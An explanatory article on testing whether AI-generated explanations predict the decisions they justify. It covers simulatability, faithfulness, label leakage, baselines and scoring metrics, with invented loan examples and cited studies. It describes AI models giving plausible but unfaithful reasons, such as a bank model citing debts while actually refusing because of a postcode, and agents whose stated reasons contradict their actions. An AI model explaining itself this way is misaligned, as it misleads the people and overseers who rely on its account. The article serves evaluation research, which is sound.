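# Whether model-generated explanations predict the decisions they justify

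## What it means for an explanation to predict a decision

A language model that screens loan applications, grades essays or flags machine-written text can also explain each decision. Researchers can test whether these explanations predict the decisions by removing the verdict from each one and asking a person or a second model to guess it from the remaining text. If the guesses are no better than chance, the explanations gave that reader no usable information about the decisions, even if they sounded sensible.

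In an invented example, a bank's model refuses two loan applicants and writes a justification for each. The first reads, "The overall profile was weighed carefully," which would fit an approval equally well. The second reads, "Repayments on existing debts already take up 60 percent of monthly income." This text doesn't state the decision, but anyone who knows roughly how banks lend will guess refusal and would be puzzled to see it under an approval.

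An explanation distinguishes between outcomes when it is more likely to accompany one than the other. If *e* is the text of the explanation, this means the ratio P(*e* | refused) / P(*e* | approved) differs from 1. For a reader who starts at even odds, a ratio of 1 changes nothing, while a ratio of 9 raises the probability of a refusal to 90 percent. The ratio depends on how the model writes across many cases, so it cannot be determined from the wording of a single letter. If the bank's model wrote "weighed carefully" only when it refused, anyone who had seen enough of its letters could infer a refusal from the phrase.

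The deciding model is the model that makes the decision and writes the explanation. The reader is the person or separate model that tries to name the decision. Papers also use "simulator", "predictor" and "observer" for the reader.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

A text can help readers tell decisions apart and still misrepresent how the model made them. Suppose the bank's model refused the second applicant because of a postcode rather than the debts. A reader would still predict the refusal from the debt text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that papers often conflate: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The debt text would be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think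 this combination may be the worst case when the stakes are legal, as when a judge sees a model's forecast of reoffending and takes the attached reasons for the model's own. People write such texts too. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, cites evidence that talk of "leadership" or "originality" in admissions decisions often disguises racial or gender discrimination. The vague text, by contrast, may be perfectly true, since the model may well have weighed everything in the file, but nobody can use it.

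Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks faithful does not help, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Simulatability is the degree to which a reader can predict a model's outputs, so it replaces the reader's opinion of the explanation with a prediction that can be checked against what the model does. Researchers disagree about whether a correct prediction is also evidence that the explanation is faithful.

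Lipton had earlier used "simulatability" in a stricter sense, for models so simple that a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Nobody can do this with a language model. The present use goes back to two exercises for human subjects that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and has to name the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and has to find a change to the input that would produce a different, desired output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use "simulatability" for the property these exercises measure, and they ran versions of both on students.

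### Reasoning and rationalizing explanations

A model may write its reasons before or after it decides. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, called the first order reasoning and the second rationalizing. They fine-tuned GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, on explanations that crowd workers had written for multiple-choice questions. In the reasoning setting, the prompt contained the question and the options but no answer, and ended in "commonsense says". A separate classifier then read the explanation and chose an answer. In the rationalizing setting, the prompt also contained an answer, followed by "because". Current chat models can produce either kind of explanation on request. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, collected both from the same models. The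 first was a chain of thought, in which the model works step by step towards its answer, and the second was a post-hoc explanation, in which it justifies an answer that it has already given and is not allowed to change.

Anyone testing an explanation needs to know whether it was generated before or after the decision, because the two kinds can fail differently. A rationalizing explanation is generated with the verdict already known and may simply reveal it, a fault known as label leakage. A reasoning explanation can point to an outcome that the model then does not choose. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports this second failure in a model trained to label cases and explain them as separate tasks, with nothing to tie the explanation to the label. When its explanations did not leak the label, they tended to mislead the reader.

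The order of explanation and answer does not always make a difference, though. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the reasoning and rationalizing explanations of Rajani and colleagues were nearly identical, and that people predicted the model equally well from either. The survey suggests that the GPT model may not have depended on the answer in its prompt.

### What the reader gets to see

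An experimenter can put four different things in front of the reader, and each answers its own question.

| The reader sees | Question |
|---|---|
| The case alone | How well can the reader guess the decision with no explanation? |
| The explanation alone | Does the text by itself discriminate between outcomes? |
| The case and the explanation | Does the explanation add to what the case already gives away? |
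| The explanation and an altered case | Does the explanation tell the reader how the model would decide if the facts were different? |

A reader can sometimes predict a decision from the case alone. Almost any lender will refuse an applicant without income or assets, so a reader who sees only the loan file can guess the refusal without an explanation. The reader's accuracy when shown only the case is the input-only baseline.

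In the explanation-only test, a reader predicts the decision without seeing the file. The debt text passes this test and the vague text fails. The ranking can change when the reader also has the file. If the file shows the debts on its first page, a competent reader would have predicted the refusal anyway, and the debt text adds little. The justification "The deciding factor was the length of current employment" is not enough to predict the decision on its own, because the job might have lasted ten years or six weeks. But a reader who also has a file showing six weeks has strong reason to predict refusal. An explanation's result on the explanation-only test therefore doesn't establish how much it adds to the file.

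The measure of what it adds is the simulatability gain, the reader's accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. With *x* for the case, *e* for the explanation and *d* for the decision:

gain = Acc(*d* | *x*, *e*) − Acc(*d* | *x*)

Hase and colleagues used the same reader, a mid-sized language model called T5, for all three conditions. They trained it to predict the deciding model's outputs, randomly leaving out either the case or the explanation so that it learned to predict from the other alone.

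In an early study by Rajani and colleagues, a classifier chose among three answers to each question. On the development set, it got 63.8 percent right without explanations, 84.5 percent with human-written explanations but not the question, and 89.8 percent with both. Most of the improvement therefore remained without the question. But the crowd workers who wrote the explanations knew the right answer, and 58 percent of their explanations contained it, so Rajani and colleagues present the result only as an upper bound on what explanations could contribute. The result also concerns correct answers rather than a model's decisions.

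If the reader has to predict the verdict on an altered case, they can be shown the original verdict. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) divides this task into two phases, using a model that answers questions about a passage. In the first phase, the reader sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question about the same passage, and predicts the model's answer to the changed question. In the second phase, the reader also sees the explanation before predicting. Any difference in accuracy comes from the explanation. For the loan, the experimenter might clear the applicant's debts and change nothing else. The explanation that cites debt suggests that the model would now approve the loan. If the postcode was the real cause, the model will refuse again and the reader's prediction will be wrong. The vague explanation doesn't help the reader predict the decision in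 either case.

Doshi-Velez and Kim first described a task in which the person had to invent the change to the case. Hase and Bansal instead had the experimenter supply the edited case and asked the reader only for a prediction, because that scales better than collecting creative answers. Readers can still disagree about which other cases an explanation covers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a model that answers whether a monkey would outlive a human on average, with the explanation that humans live about 80 years, so a monkey would not. The explanation omits the monkey's lifespan, so people who apply it to another animal will rely on different background knowledge. The paper therefore narrows the task by asking annotators to judge whether the original question, answer and explanation together entail an answer to the altered question. If they entail none, the altered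 question counts as unpredictable.

### The model's decision and the correct answer

In all four conditions the reader has to predict the model's decision, even if that decision is wrong. Suppose the bank's written policy caps repayments at 40 percent of income, and a third applicant pays 35 percent, so the application should be approved. One loan, with repayments of 20 percent of income, appears twice in the file. The model counts it twice, arrives at 55 percent and refuses. A reader who has only the file, and who notices the duplicate, will wrongly predict that the model approved the application. A reader who also has the explanation "repayments come to 55 percent of income" can predict the refusal.

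An evaluator who scored this reader against the bank's policy would conclude that the explanation did harm, since it moved the reader from a right answer to a wrong one. An evaluator who scored the reader against the model's decision would conclude that the explanation worked, since it led the reader to predict that decision. It also showed where the model's mistake lay. Doshi-Velez and Kim accordingly asked people to simulate the model's output "regardless of the true output". Jacovi and Goldberg likewise argue that evaluations of faithfulness should not use human-provided correct answers, because people should be able to interpret a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a similar definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, which distinguishes describing how a model decided from giving a sound argument for the right answer, which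 does not depend on the model.

The model's decision and the correct label are easy to confuse as targets because a good model's decisions are usually correct. If the model is right in nine cases out of ten, a reader who ignores it and solves the task correctly can predict 90 percent of its decisions. Hase and colleagues point to a 2020 study by Kumar and Talukdar in which people saw only generated explanations and tried to recover the correct label. This closely resembles an explanation-only test, but it doesn't measure whether people can predict the model's decision.

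Experimenters have two simple defences. One is to choose cases so that the deciding model is right in half and wrong in half, as Hase and Bansal did. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) use the same balance in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* and point out that a reader who always gives the correct answer can expect a score of 0.5. The other defence is to tell readers plainly what they are predicting. Hong and Roth called the deciding model a "robot" and told participants to guess the robot's answer, setting aside their own view of the right one. Instructions are the weaker defence because readers can ignore them.

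### From resemblance to prediction

Researchers at first scored written explanations by comparing them with what people had written, not by whether they predicted decisions. *Rationalization* (2017) made resemblance the stated aim. Its system was meant to produce the explanation a human would most likely give if they were controlling the software agent. The explanation had to give some insight into what the agent was doing, but it did not have to reflect the agent's real decision process accurately. The usual measure was BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts the phrases a text shares with a human-written reference.

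Hase and colleagues object that BLEU can favor an explanation for a decision the model didn't make. If the correct label is A and the model chooses B, the human reference supports A, so a generated explanation that also supports A will score higher than one that accounts for B. In the double-counted loan example, the highest score would go to a letter explaining why the bank approved the loan, even though the bank had refused it.

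In their experiments, they scored four ways of generating explanations by BLEU and by leakage-adjusted simulatability, a version of the simulatability gain that corrects for explanations that reveal the verdict. On SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the four BLEU scores were nearly equal, between 19.4 and 20.9. But the adjusted gains ranged from −15.8 percentage points, where the explanations made the reader much worse at predicting the verdict, to +6.7.

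People's ratings of explanations may be no better a guide to how well they predict decisions. Hase and Bansal had students rate the quality of several kinds of algorithmic explanation, such as lists of weighted words, and found no sign that higher-rated explanations were more helpful for predicting a model's decisions in altered cases. The study had only 32 students and wide margins of error, so it could have missed a modest link.

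## Running the explanation-only test and setting its baseline

An explanation-only test produces a score, such as the reader identifying 80 percent of the decisions correctly. That score means little unless the experimenter also knows what the reader would have scored without the explanations. If a bank refuses four in five applicants, for example, someone who answers "refused" every time also scores 80 percent without reading any explanations.

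### From cases to guesses

The experimenter draws a sample of cases, say 200 loan applications from the past year, runs the deciding model on each, and stores each decision with its explanation. The reader will later have to name the stored decision. The experimenter also notes whether the model wrote the explanation before or after it decided.

Next, the experimenter must remove the verdict from the text. If the model returns a label and a comment in separate fields, the experimenter drops the label. But the comment may end with "I therefore recommend declining this application", and a reader who sees that sentence can predict the decision without the reasons. Experimenters can mask such wording, though it is hard to remove all of it and leave the reasons intact.

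A reader that learns from examples needs separate sets of explanations for training and testing, and all explanations of the same case should go in the same set. Suppose the bank's model handled each of 200 applicants' applications five times, producing 1,000 letters. If the experimenter randomly holds back a fifth of the letters for testing, almost every applicant in the test set will also appear in the training set. A classifier can then memorize that the model refused the applicant with the bakery, and answer "refused" whenever a letter mentions a bakery, whatever reasons the letter gives. Near-duplicates, such as two applications from one household, cause the same problem.

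The choice of reader affects what a good score means. A trained classifier learns from hundreds or thousands of explanations paired with their decisions, so it can pick up patterns no outsider would know about, such as a model using "weighed carefully" only when it refuses. It will also pick up differences in length or tone. Its success shows that the explanations and decisions are correlated, but the stated reasons may not be what connects them. A prompted model gets only an instruction, the list of possible decisions and one explanation at a time. It has to rely on general knowledge of lending, so its success is better evidence that the content of the letter points to the decision. Its predictions may assume the wrong refusal rate for the bank, which the experimenter can correct by stating the rate in the prompt. People can also do this job, but they are slow and have to be paid.

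Hase and colleagues compared their trained reader, T5, with people. The paper's first three authors acted as readers for 600 items, some with explanations written by people and some by a model. They divided the roles at random for each item so that nobody had to guess from an explanation after seeing the case. From the explanation alone, the people named the answer for 428 items and T5 for 386. These rates don't describe explanations in general, because they had picked the items to include a mix of T5's successes and failures. The people, who had no training period, got 87 of the 214 items that T5 failed on right, so a poor score can be due to the reader rather than the explanation.

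### Early explanation-only classifiers

Researchers first trained such readers on human-written explanations. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu and colleagues (2018) collected explanations for the sentence pairs in SNLI. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and a label states whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Crowd workers saw the pair and its label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote an explanation. Camburu and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the label from the explanation alone. It got 96.83 percent right on the test set, where guessing would be right about a third of the time because the three labels are about equally common.

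The experiment was meant to help build a system that writes an explanation first and then picks a label from that text, without using the original sentences again. This can work only if the explanation is enough to determine the label. The finished system reached 81.71 percent accuracy. Since the second stage did so well on human explanations, most of the lost accuracy must have come from the explanations that the first stage wrote.

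The writers were people who knew the correct label, as in the study by Rajani and colleagues, so the 96.83 percent is not evidence about a model's decisions. The collection method also made the reader's task easier. Camburu and colleagues had asked for self-contained explanations, preferring "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". Some workers also used set phrases that matched the label, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs. Camburu and colleagues searched for explanations that closely followed such templates and collected new ones for 11 percent of the dataset, but a classifier could still learn subtler differences in form.

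They also gave an example of an explanation that cannot pass the test. "A woman is a person" correctly explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park". It explains equally well why the same premise contradicts "There is no person in the park", so a reader who sees only the explanation can't tell whether it justifies entailment or contradiction.

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, built a system that writes three explanations for each sentence pair, each arguing for a different label. A classifier then picks the label. For a premise about a child reaching up to touch a plane's propeller and the hypothesis that the child is playing with a ball, the explanation for entailment was "A propeller is a type of ball." In the NILE-PH version, the classifier sees only the three explanations. It reached between 84.13 and 88.11 percent on SNLI, depending on how it combined them,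 while a comparable classifier with access to the sentences reached 91.49 percent. On MNLI, which contains other kinds of text and was not used to train the system, the best version of NILE-PH fell to about 61 percent and the classifier with the sentences to about 79 percent.

This explanation-only reader has an unusual task because it compares three rival arguments and can reject one for being absurd. A reader in the loan example has only one letter and has to work out which decision it supports.

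Kumar and Talukdar also report "explanation accuracy", for which five annotators judged, yes or no, whether each explanation was correct for the first 100 test items. For the best version of NILE-PH, the annotators accepted 78 of the 100 on average, and all five accepted 66. By this account, the annotators rated the quality of the explanations and did not have to predict anything, although Hase and colleagues describe the measure as people's success at recovering the correct label.

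The same kind of reader predicts answers less accurately from a model's explanations than from people's. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained T5 to predict the correct answer from human explanations, then tested it on explanations from two other T5 models. One wrote its explanation from the case alone, and the other produced an answer along with the explanation. They used e-SNLI and CoS-E, a set of explanations that Rajani and colleagues collected for commonsense questions, in versions with three and five answer options. For CoS-E, the reader saw the options but not the question.

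| Percent of correct answers named | e-SNLI, 3 labels | CoS-E, 3 options | CoS-E, 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanations | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Model explanations, written with an answer | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| Model explanations, written from the case alone | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Random guess | 33.3 | 33.3 | 20 |

Even the weakest explanations beat a random guess by about 20 points. The gap between the human and model explanations is harder to interpret. The target was the correct answer, so an explanation that accurately pointed to a model's wrong answer counted as a miss. The reader was also trained only on human explanations and may have been less accurate on a different style. Training the reader on a model's own explanations and having it predict that model's decisions avoids both problems.

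Wiegreffe and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the reader lost without the question. With human explanations and five options, adding the question raised accuracy from 68.63 to 80.84 percent. On e-SNLI, where the explanations are self-contained, it added only one point. One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation reads, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Like the loan letter that cited only the length of employment, this explanation is written for a reader who can see the case, so a low score on the explanation-only test is weaker evidence against it.

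### Scoring the guesses

In an invented test, a bank's model refuses 160 of 200 applicants and approves 40. A reader goes through the letters and makes these guesses:

| | Reader guesses "refused" | Reader guesses "approved" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refused | 150 | 10 | 160 |
| Model approved | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of all guesses that are right. Here it is (150 + 10) / 200, or 80 percent, the same as a reader would get by always answering "refused".

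Balanced accuracy is the share of correct guesses within each outcome, averaged over the outcomes:

balanced accuracy = ½ (150/160 + 10/40) = ½ (93.75% + 25%) = 59.4%

A reader that always gives the same answer scores 100 percent on one decision and 0 percent on the other, which averages to 50 percent no matter how unevenly the decisions are split. With three possible decisions, the average is one third. The reader in the example is therefore somewhat better than chance, and its weakness is almost entirely in predicting approvals.

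Many readers can also state how confident they are, which makes it possible to measure how well they rank the cases. The measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen refusal gets a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen approval, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. For example, a reader might put the probability of refusal at 90 percent for every refused applicant and 60 percent for every approved one. It would answer "refused" every time and score 80 percent on accuracy, but its AUROC would be 1, because any cut-off between those two values would separate the groups perfectly. If a reader gives only guesses without confidence, as in the table, AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

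AUROC ignores whether the stated probabilities are right, and log loss measures that. If *q*(*d*ᵢ) is the probability that the reader gave to the decision the model really made in case *i*, then over *N* cases

log loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *q*(*d*ᵢ)

A lower log loss is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. A reader who ignores the letters and always puts the probability of refusal at 80 percent has a log loss of 0.722 bits. If the reader in the table claimed 95 percent confidence in every guess, its log loss would be 0.924 bits, which is worse than ignoring the letters. The model had actually refused in 83 percent of the cases where this reader guessed "refused" and in 50 percent of those where it guessed "approved". If the reader used those percentages as its probabilities of refusal, its log loss would drop to 0.685 bits.

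Mutual information measures how much the guesses reduce uncertainty about the decisions. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With *D* for the decision and *G* for the guess,

I(*D*; *G*) = H(*D*) − H(*D* | *G*)

where H(*D*) is the uncertainty before anyone sees the guess:

H(*D*) = −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits

When the reader guesses "refused", the chance of a refusal is 150/180, which leaves 0.650 bits of uncertainty about the decision. When the reader guesses "approved", the chance of a refusal is 10/20, which leaves 1 bit. The reader guesses "refused" nine times in ten, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 0.650 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.685 bits. The guesses therefore reduce the initial uncertainty of 0.722 bits by about 0.037 bits, or 5 percent.

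Mutual information does not measure whether the guesses are right. A reader who always guessed the opposite decision would have zero accuracy but the full 0.722 bits, because reversing the guesses would recover every decision. Mutual information is therefore best reported alongside balanced accuracy.

The reader sees only the letters, so its guesses cannot contain more information about the decisions than the letters do. Sampling error aside, the letters therefore contain at least 0.037 bits, and a better reader might extract more. V-information, a related measure, is defined relative to the reader.

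### What the score has to beat

The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always naming the most common decision. A reader that beats it must be responding to something in the letters, but a reader can respond to the letters and still only match it. In the example, half of the applications the reader marks as approved were approved, compared with one in five overall, so the letters contained some signal that accuracy alone doesn't show.

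For the input-only baseline, the same kind of reader gets the case instead of the explanation. Suppose a reader correctly predicts 90 percent of the bank's decisions from the files and 85 percent from the letters. The letters might only summarize the files, because a list of the applicant's income and debts can be enough to predict many decisions without showing how the model weighed those facts. If the reader does better with the letters than with the files, the letters contain something about the decision that the reader could not work out from the files. That could be the model's weighing of the facts or a verdict that the masking missed. A score below the baseline doesn't mean the explanation is bad, because a letter that gives one real reason leaves out most of the file.

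Cases can contain unintended cues to the answer. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier predicted 67 percent of SNLI labels correctly from the hypothesis alone, even though judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise requires seeing the premise. Words like "nobody" and "sleeping" appeared mostly in contradictions. An experimenter who didn't measure accuracy without the explanations, the input-only baseline, might credit the explanations for accuracy that such cues could produce. Prompted models can raise this baseline further because, as Poché and colleagues argue, they often solve the case themselves instead of simulating the deciding model. Studies of altered cases rescale the improvement over a no-explanation baseline and call the result the normalized simulatability gain.

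Shuffling the explanations between cases shows how well this reader would score by chance on this mix of decisions. The experimenter reassigns the explanations at random, scores each guess against the decision its explanation is now paired with, and repeats this many times. In the example, the reader's 20 guesses of "approved" would match an approval four times on average, and ten or more would match in only about one shuffle in 700, so luck does not easily account for the reader's result. For a trained classifier, the stricter procedure is to shuffle the training set as well and retrain, which shows how well the classifier can appear to do when explanations and decisions are unrelated.

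An experimenter can also swap letters only between applicants who got the same decision. A reader who sees only the letter will score exactly as before, because each refusal still comes with a refusal letter. The swap is informative when the reader also has the file, because a letter about someone else's debts no longer matches it. If the score still doesn't drop, the reader was using the letter to learn the decision and ignoring whether its reasons applied to the case.

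Kumar and Talukdar found this in a version of NILE that takes both the sentences and the explanations as input. With the right explanations, it predicted 91.6 percent of labels correctly. When they replaced each explanation with one that supported the same label but came from another sentence pair, it still predicted 88.1 percent correctly. It had presumably learned to recognize, say, an entailment explanation by its form, and then to use only the sentences to determine whether entailment was the right label. Kumar and Talukdar trained another version with extra examples in which it had to score an explanation from a different pair lower than the right one. That version predicted 91.3 percent of labels correctly with the right explanations and 35.3 percent, close to chance, with explanations from other pairs.

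They also erased the sentences and left only the explanations. The version that had ignored the content then scored 69.4 percent, compared with 46.1 percent for the corrected version. The comparison is rough because neither version had trained on explanations alone, but it suggests that explanations can do well on an explanation-only test because of their form.

The remaining baseline is a text that contains no reasons. *REV* (2022) constructs one by joining the case and the label into a plain statement, which it calls a "vacuous" rationale. For a loan it might read, "The application from the nurse with two existing loans was refused." A reader who sees this will name the decision every time, so a perfect score proves little when the decision is still in the text. To measure what the reasons add after masking, the experimenter needs a text that omits both the reasons and the decision but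 keeps the rest of a usual explanation, such as the topic, the bank's rules and the standard phrases.

In automated grading, one model often answers a question and a second model, the judge, decides whether the answer meets a written criterion from a rubric. The judge's explanation often repeats the criterion before discussing the answer, and the criterion may itself help predict the verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether the criterion alone predicts the verdict. They took 5,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by clinicians, and had four models respond. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, marked each criterion as met or not met. They then trained a classifier to predict these marks from the criterion, without the conversation, the response or any explanation.

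The classifier's balanced accuracy on verdicts it had not trained on ranged from 80.1 to 88.1 percent, depending on which model had written the responses. Plain accuracy would have obscured this, because the classifier scored 82.6 to 90.0 percent, while always naming the more common verdict would have scored 76.0 to 89.4 percent, depending on the model and on whether the test used the main benchmark or its harder variant. Criteria the judge marked as unmet were longer on average and contained words such as "fail" and "not" more often.

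The exact figures may be unreliable. Bagaria and colleagues report scores from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the development data serves once as the test set, and from a separate held-out set. The two sets of scores agree to three decimals on all 20 measures, which would be very unlikely if they were independent estimates. Bagaria and colleagues also describe an 80/20 split but don't say whether they kept criteria from the same conversation on the same side of the split, and each conversation has about nine criteria. The broader finding, that criteria predict verdicts well above chance, is better supported because the same pattern appeared with three other classifiers and on a smaller non-medical benchmark.

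A criterion can predict the verdict even when the judge is careful, because some criteria are harder to meet: a response is more likely to omit an exact starting dose than advice to see a doctor. To account for this, Bagaria and colleagues had a model write two responses for each criterion, one to satisfy it and one to violate it. A judge that based its verdict on the response should have changed that verdict accordingly. It did so in 37.7 percent of 493 pairs and changed it in the wrong direction in 17.8 percent. Although the researchers inspected the responses, some may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended. When they instead kept the response and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the judge reversed its verdict as expected in 16.8 percent of cases for one responding model and 32.2 percent for another.

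This baseline can change the conclusion about a judge's explanations. Suppose a reader identifies a judge's decisions from its explanations with a balanced accuracy of 0.85. That is 0.35 above chance, but if the same reader scores 0.82 from the criteria alone, the rest of the explanation adds only 0.03.

### Which cases and texts to keep

The sample has to contain enough of each decision. In the loan example, the balanced accuracy of 59.4 percent has an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 52 to 66 percent, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only 40 approvals. With 100 refusals and 100 approvals, and a reader as accurate on each as before, the interval would have been 54 to 64 percent. Sampling the decisions equally doesn't change the expected balanced accuracy, but it does change accuracy and log loss, which then no longer describe performance on the bank's usual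 mix of decisions.

If there are only 16 refusals and four approvals, and the reader correctly identifies 15 of the refusals and one of the approvals, balanced accuracy is again 59.4 percent, but the interval runs from roughly 37 to 81 percent. Mutual information is even less reliable in a sample this small, because even random guesses match the decisions a little by chance, which raises the estimate. This adds about 0.004 bits on average with 200 cases and about 0.036 bits with 20, which is as much as the whole result in the example.

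A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for any of these scores. The experimenter draws a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, computes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. Bagaria and colleagues did this 10,000 times. If there are several explanations per case, the experimenter should draw whole cases, since five letters about one applicant are not independent.

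The decision and its explanation also have to come from the same run. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse an applicant in one run and approve the same applicant in the next. If the experimenter pairs the refusal with the explanation for the approval, a reader who correctly infers an approval from that explanation will be marked wrong.

Some explanations argue for approval when the model decided to refuse. Removing these as glitches, or asking the model for better versions, is the opposite error, because they are failures that the test should count. Without them, the reader's score rises even though the model hasn't become any better at explaining itself.

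*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) reports how often such contradictions arose in a large set of decisions. The study used populations of 12 to 48 agents, all running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model. Each agent had to escalate or dismiss a security alert, and the aim was to find out how far a few agents that always dismissed could sway the others. Each agent wrote an answer and a one-sentence reason, but the program chose the agent's action by sampling from the probabilities the model gave to the two options. An agent that had just argued for escalating could therefore dismiss the alert, especially when the probabilities were close to even.

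In runs where agents could read one another's reasons, the action taken differed from the one the model had argued for in 27.2 percent of 92,874 decisions. The program discarded the reasons that didn't match. It had the model write a new reason for the drawn action in 11.0 percent of all decisions and left the reason blank in 16.2 percent. In runs where reasons were hidden, the action differed from the one argued for in 3.3 percent of 51,482 decisions.

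A reader who could always tell which action a text argued for would name the agent's action 72.8 percent of the time from the original reasons. After the replacement, the same reader would be right every time, provided that the new reasons argued for the action as requested. Magistrali and Shani made the replacement because they needed reasons that fitted the actions for agents to read, and they describe the new ones as "post hoc justifications". But anyone who ran an explanation-only test on the cleaned records would conclude that the agents' reasons predicted their actions perfectly, when more than a quarter of the originals had argued for a different action. An experimenter using records like these should restore the discarded texts. Blank explanations should also stay in the sample, with the reader guessing from the base rate alone.

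## Explanations that give the verdict away

An explanation can reveal a decision without giving a reason for it, which is called label leakage. For example, the wording of a bank's letter may still reveal a refusal after the word "declined" is masked. Researchers have tried to measure leakage, correct scores for it and remove it from the text. Each method must distinguish words that merely reveal a decision from words that justify it, but sometimes the same words do both.

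### How a letter can reveal a refusal

Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant whose repayments take up 60 percent of her income. Any of these letters could let a reader name the decision:

| Letter | How it reveals the refusal |
|---|---|
| "We have declined your application." | States the verdict |
| "The bank is unable to lend the amount requested." | Paraphrases the verdict |
| "The overall profile was weighed carefully." | Contains a phrase that the model writes only when it refuses |
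| "Repayments take up 60 percent of income, and the bank's limit is 40 percent." | Gives a reason that settles the outcome |

Masking "declined", "refused" and similar words removes plain statements of the decision but leaves paraphrases and stock phrases that also reveal it. The letter about repayments reveals the decision as surely as the other explanations in the table, though most people would call it the best of them.

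Explanations of language tasks vary in the same way. Hase and colleagues give the example of a model explaining why "exhaustion" is the answer to a question about what marathon runners are prone to if they push themselves too hard. Its explanation, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", nearly repeats the answer. An explanation's sentence form can also reveal the label. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* that for sentence pairs like those in SNLI, "A is a B" usually accompanies entailment and "A is not a B" contradiction, so a reader can often guess the label without knowing what A and B are.

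An explanation that reveals the label scores well on some metrics and badly on others. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak the label for about 97 percent of e-SNLI and 85 percent of CoS-E. Wiegreffe and colleagues made nearly the same measurement and got similar figures, but reported them as a reader's accuracy. These would be excellent scores in an explanation-only test.

Hase and colleagues want to know whether an explanation's content helps a reader who also has the case. They do not think that leaking the verdict makes an explanation bad, but a stated verdict can help that reader even if they use nothing else in the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports an extreme example. In tests that replaced the class names with anonymous labels, naming the predicted class scored higher than every explanation method tested.

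Stated answers also do not account for all of the 85 percent. Rajani and colleagues had found that 58 percent of the CoS-E explanations contained the correct answer. A reader that recognized all of these answers and guessed among three options for the rest would be right about 72 percent of the time. The remaining 13 points must come from paraphrases, patterns of wording or real reasons, and the leak rate does not show which.

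### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues' metric, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), starts from the simulatability gain. For each case, the reader predicts the decision from the case alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the reader predicts it correctly from the explanation alone, the case goes into the leaking group; otherwise, it goes into the non-leaking group.

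Let **1**[*d* | …] be 1 if the reader names the decision correctly from the material after the bar, and 0 if not. With *n*₁ leaking and *n*₀ non-leaking cases,

LAS₁ = (1/*n*₁) Σ (**1**[*d*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ] − **1**[*d*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ]), summed over leaking cases

LAS₀ = (1/*n*₀) Σ (**1**[*d*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ] − **1**[*d*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ]), summed over non-leaking cases

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

The plain average gives both groups equal weight, however many cases each contains. In an invented test with ten loan applications, eight letters leak and two do not:

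| | Cases | Correct from the file | Correct from file and letter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 6 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Non-leaking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 7 | 9 | 0.20 |

The raw gain is 0.20, and LAS is ½ (0.25 + 0) = 0.125. LAS is positive even though the letters that did not leak were no help, because the leaking group counts for half of it. LAS therefore reduces the influence of leakage when most cases leak, but does not remove it.

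Equal weighting also makes the score depend heavily on a few cases. LAS would have been 0.375 if the reader had got both non-leaking cases right with the letter, and −0.125 if it had got both wrong. LAS is undefined when every letter leaks, because the non-leaking group is empty and calculating LAS₀ would require dividing by zero.

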